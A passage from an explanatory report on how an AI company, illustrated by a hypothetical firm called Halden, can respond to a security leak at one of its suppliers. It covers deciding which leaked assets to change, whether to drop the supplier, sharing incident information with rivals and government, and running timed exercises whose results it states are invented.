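| Launch date five weeks away | Five weeks | Move the launch | Rarely |
| Delivery schedule for servers | Until delivery | New dates and another haulier | If someone might tamper with them |
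| Network addresses and remote entry routes | Until Halden replaces them | New addresses; close old routes | Usually |
| Floor plan | As long as the building stands | New door codes, camera positions and guard schedules | Usually, though the walls stay where they are |
| Training method | See the formula | None | |

A change is worth making if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose new network addresses would cost $2 million. Halden thinks there is a 30% chance that the intruder copied the network diagram. If so, it expects $20 million in harm, and it thinks new addresses would prevent 80% of that. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $4.8 million, so Halden should make the change.

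A sudden change can also confirm that the stolen information was correct. If Halden reschedules its launch the day after its public-relations firm is breached, anyone who has the old date will know it was real. When it can safely wait, Halden should make the change along with routine ones.

### Ending the contract or repairing the relationship

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its security requirements for all of them. It could drop Mixpanel fairly easily because many other firms sell tools for measuring website traffic. A company that found a leak at its only supplier of memory chips would have to keep buying from that supplier.

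Ending a contract stops future leaks but does not recover what has already leaked. It also removes the company's main influence over the supplier while the investigation still needs the supplier's logs and staff. Halden should therefore get the evidence, and proof that the supplier has deleted Halden's files, before making the last payment. A replacement supplier may be no safer, because it has to receive many of the same secrets, while outside experts have just examined the old supplier's systems.

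If Halden drops every supplier that admits to a breach, the others will be slower to admit theirs. A reasonable policy is to keep a supplier that reported promptly and fixed the cause, and to replace one that hid the breach or blocked the investigation. Whether to keep a supplier that was honest but careless depends mostly on how quickly Halden could replace it. Halden could also keep the supplier but send it less data, for example by moving the supplier's work to computers that Halden runs.

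### Sharing information with competitors and governments

AI companies often share suppliers, so one company's discovery of a leak can help the others. If four customers each independently have a 20% chance of noticing a leak, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. The rest benefit only if a customer that noticed tells them.

In the 2026 study that put a national deterrence strategy first, Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The researchers, from Irregular, RAND and other organisations, first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would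 take, and the researchers counted existing efforts. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. If one of 14 people changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by about 6.4 points. The top project scored 46.89, the second 46.75 and the fifth 41, so a single changed vote could have put the fifth in first place. The experts clearly thought sharing was important, but the exact rank means little. The researchers acknowledge that the groups were small and that they recruited people largely through their own professional networks.

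The two ranks also belong to different projects that the researchers later merged. Governments sharing threat intelligence with AI developers ranked second in importance, while recommendations for reporting incidents ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness. Those recommendations scored 0.59 and a permanent organisation for sharing scored only 0.08, which supports starting with a common way to report incidents. Gekker and colleagues nevertheless argue that a dedicated organisation could be far more effective than separate projects, because it would combine reporting, analysis and contact with governments in one trusted place.

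Banks, energy companies and hospitals already have such organisations, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Some leading AI companies coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership, the depth of its security work and its arrangements for sharing information day to day.

In July 2026, the US government announced a new group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The task force told AI companies to report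 incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

It is unclear which agency an AI company should call about a leak at a supplier. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, has been missing from public discussion of the task force. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a proposal to put CISA in charge of protecting the AI industry. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues instead for a dedicated centre to combine information about AI threats. Public accounts of the existing bodies mostly concern software flaws, AI-powered attacks and misbehaving models, so none is clearly responsible for a leak of an AI company's plans from its staffing agency.

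Three obstacles make companies reluctant to share.

*Liability* worries companies because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share technical information about threats. The law was due to expire on December 11, 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul has insisted that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The law has lapsed several times in two years, and a House spending bill would extend it only briefly (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law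 would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Companies can hardly build a permanent system on such short extensions. The law also deals with attacks on computers, so it would probably not cover a report about a grader who described a project to a fake consultant.

*Competition law* limits what rivals may discuss. The 2015 act exempts sharing information about threats, but it doesn't allow competitors to agree on prices or on which suppliers to boycott. Halden can tell other AI companies that intruders entered a data contractor's systems and how they did it. Each company should then decide, without consulting the others, whether to keep the contractor.

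*Classified intelligence* is hard to share because a warning can reveal how an agency obtained the information. If an agency learned of a breach by intercepting the intruders' messages, a detailed warning could lead the intruders to change their methods. Some AI company employees could get security clearances, but they may not be allowed to tell the supplier why it must rebuild a server. A short unclassified warning, such as "search your March logs for this address", is often more useful. The intelligence director's role in the task force may make such warnings easier to arrange, though it doesn't give AI company employees clearances.

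An organisation that collects reports from every AI company would itself be a valuable target. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for strong protection of its systems and strict limits on who sees what. Halden could leave its project names and plans out of its report, since the supplier's other customers need to know only how and when the intruder got in.

### Practising with measurable results

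Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate incidents such as model theft or a compromised training system. An AI company should also simulate a leak at a supplier, because this tests different things, particularly whether anyone knows what the supplier had.

Halden could run an exercise in two days. The week before, two organisers secretly choose a supplier and search the mailboxes and shared folders of everyone who works with it, to make their own list of what the supplier holds. The exercise begins on a Saturday with a message to the security team: "An intruder has been reading the staffing agency's files for ten weeks." The team actually lists files and finds accounts, but only simulates cutting off access and replacing keys, so the agency can keep working. The organisers time each step. These results are invented.

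| Measure | Target | First exercise | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list every item the supplier holds | 4 hours | 31 hours | 5 hours |
| Share of the organisers' list that the team found | 95% | 60% | 91% |
| Time to find and close the supplier's accounts | 1 hour | 6 hours, with two missed | 50 minutes |
| Time to reach a responsible person at the supplier | 2 hours | No answer until Monday | 40 minutes |
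| Time to replace every key the supplier held | 24 hours | 3 days | 20 hours |
| Time to draft warnings to other suppliers | 24 hours | Not done | 22 hours |

The share of items found matters as much as the speed, because a team can finish quickly by overlooking things. In the first exercise, most of the missing files might be email attachments that managers sent to the agency. Halden could then require staff to use a shared folder that records each file, which would make the next list more complete and faster to compile.

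The exercise should also record who made each decision and how long the others waited for it. Gekker and colleagues stress that responders need clear authority to take disruptive steps. If the security team spends five of its six hours looking for a manager who is allowed to suspend the agency's accounts, faster software won't help much. Halden should give that authority to whoever is on duty, and let the manager restore the accounts on Monday if the alarm was false.
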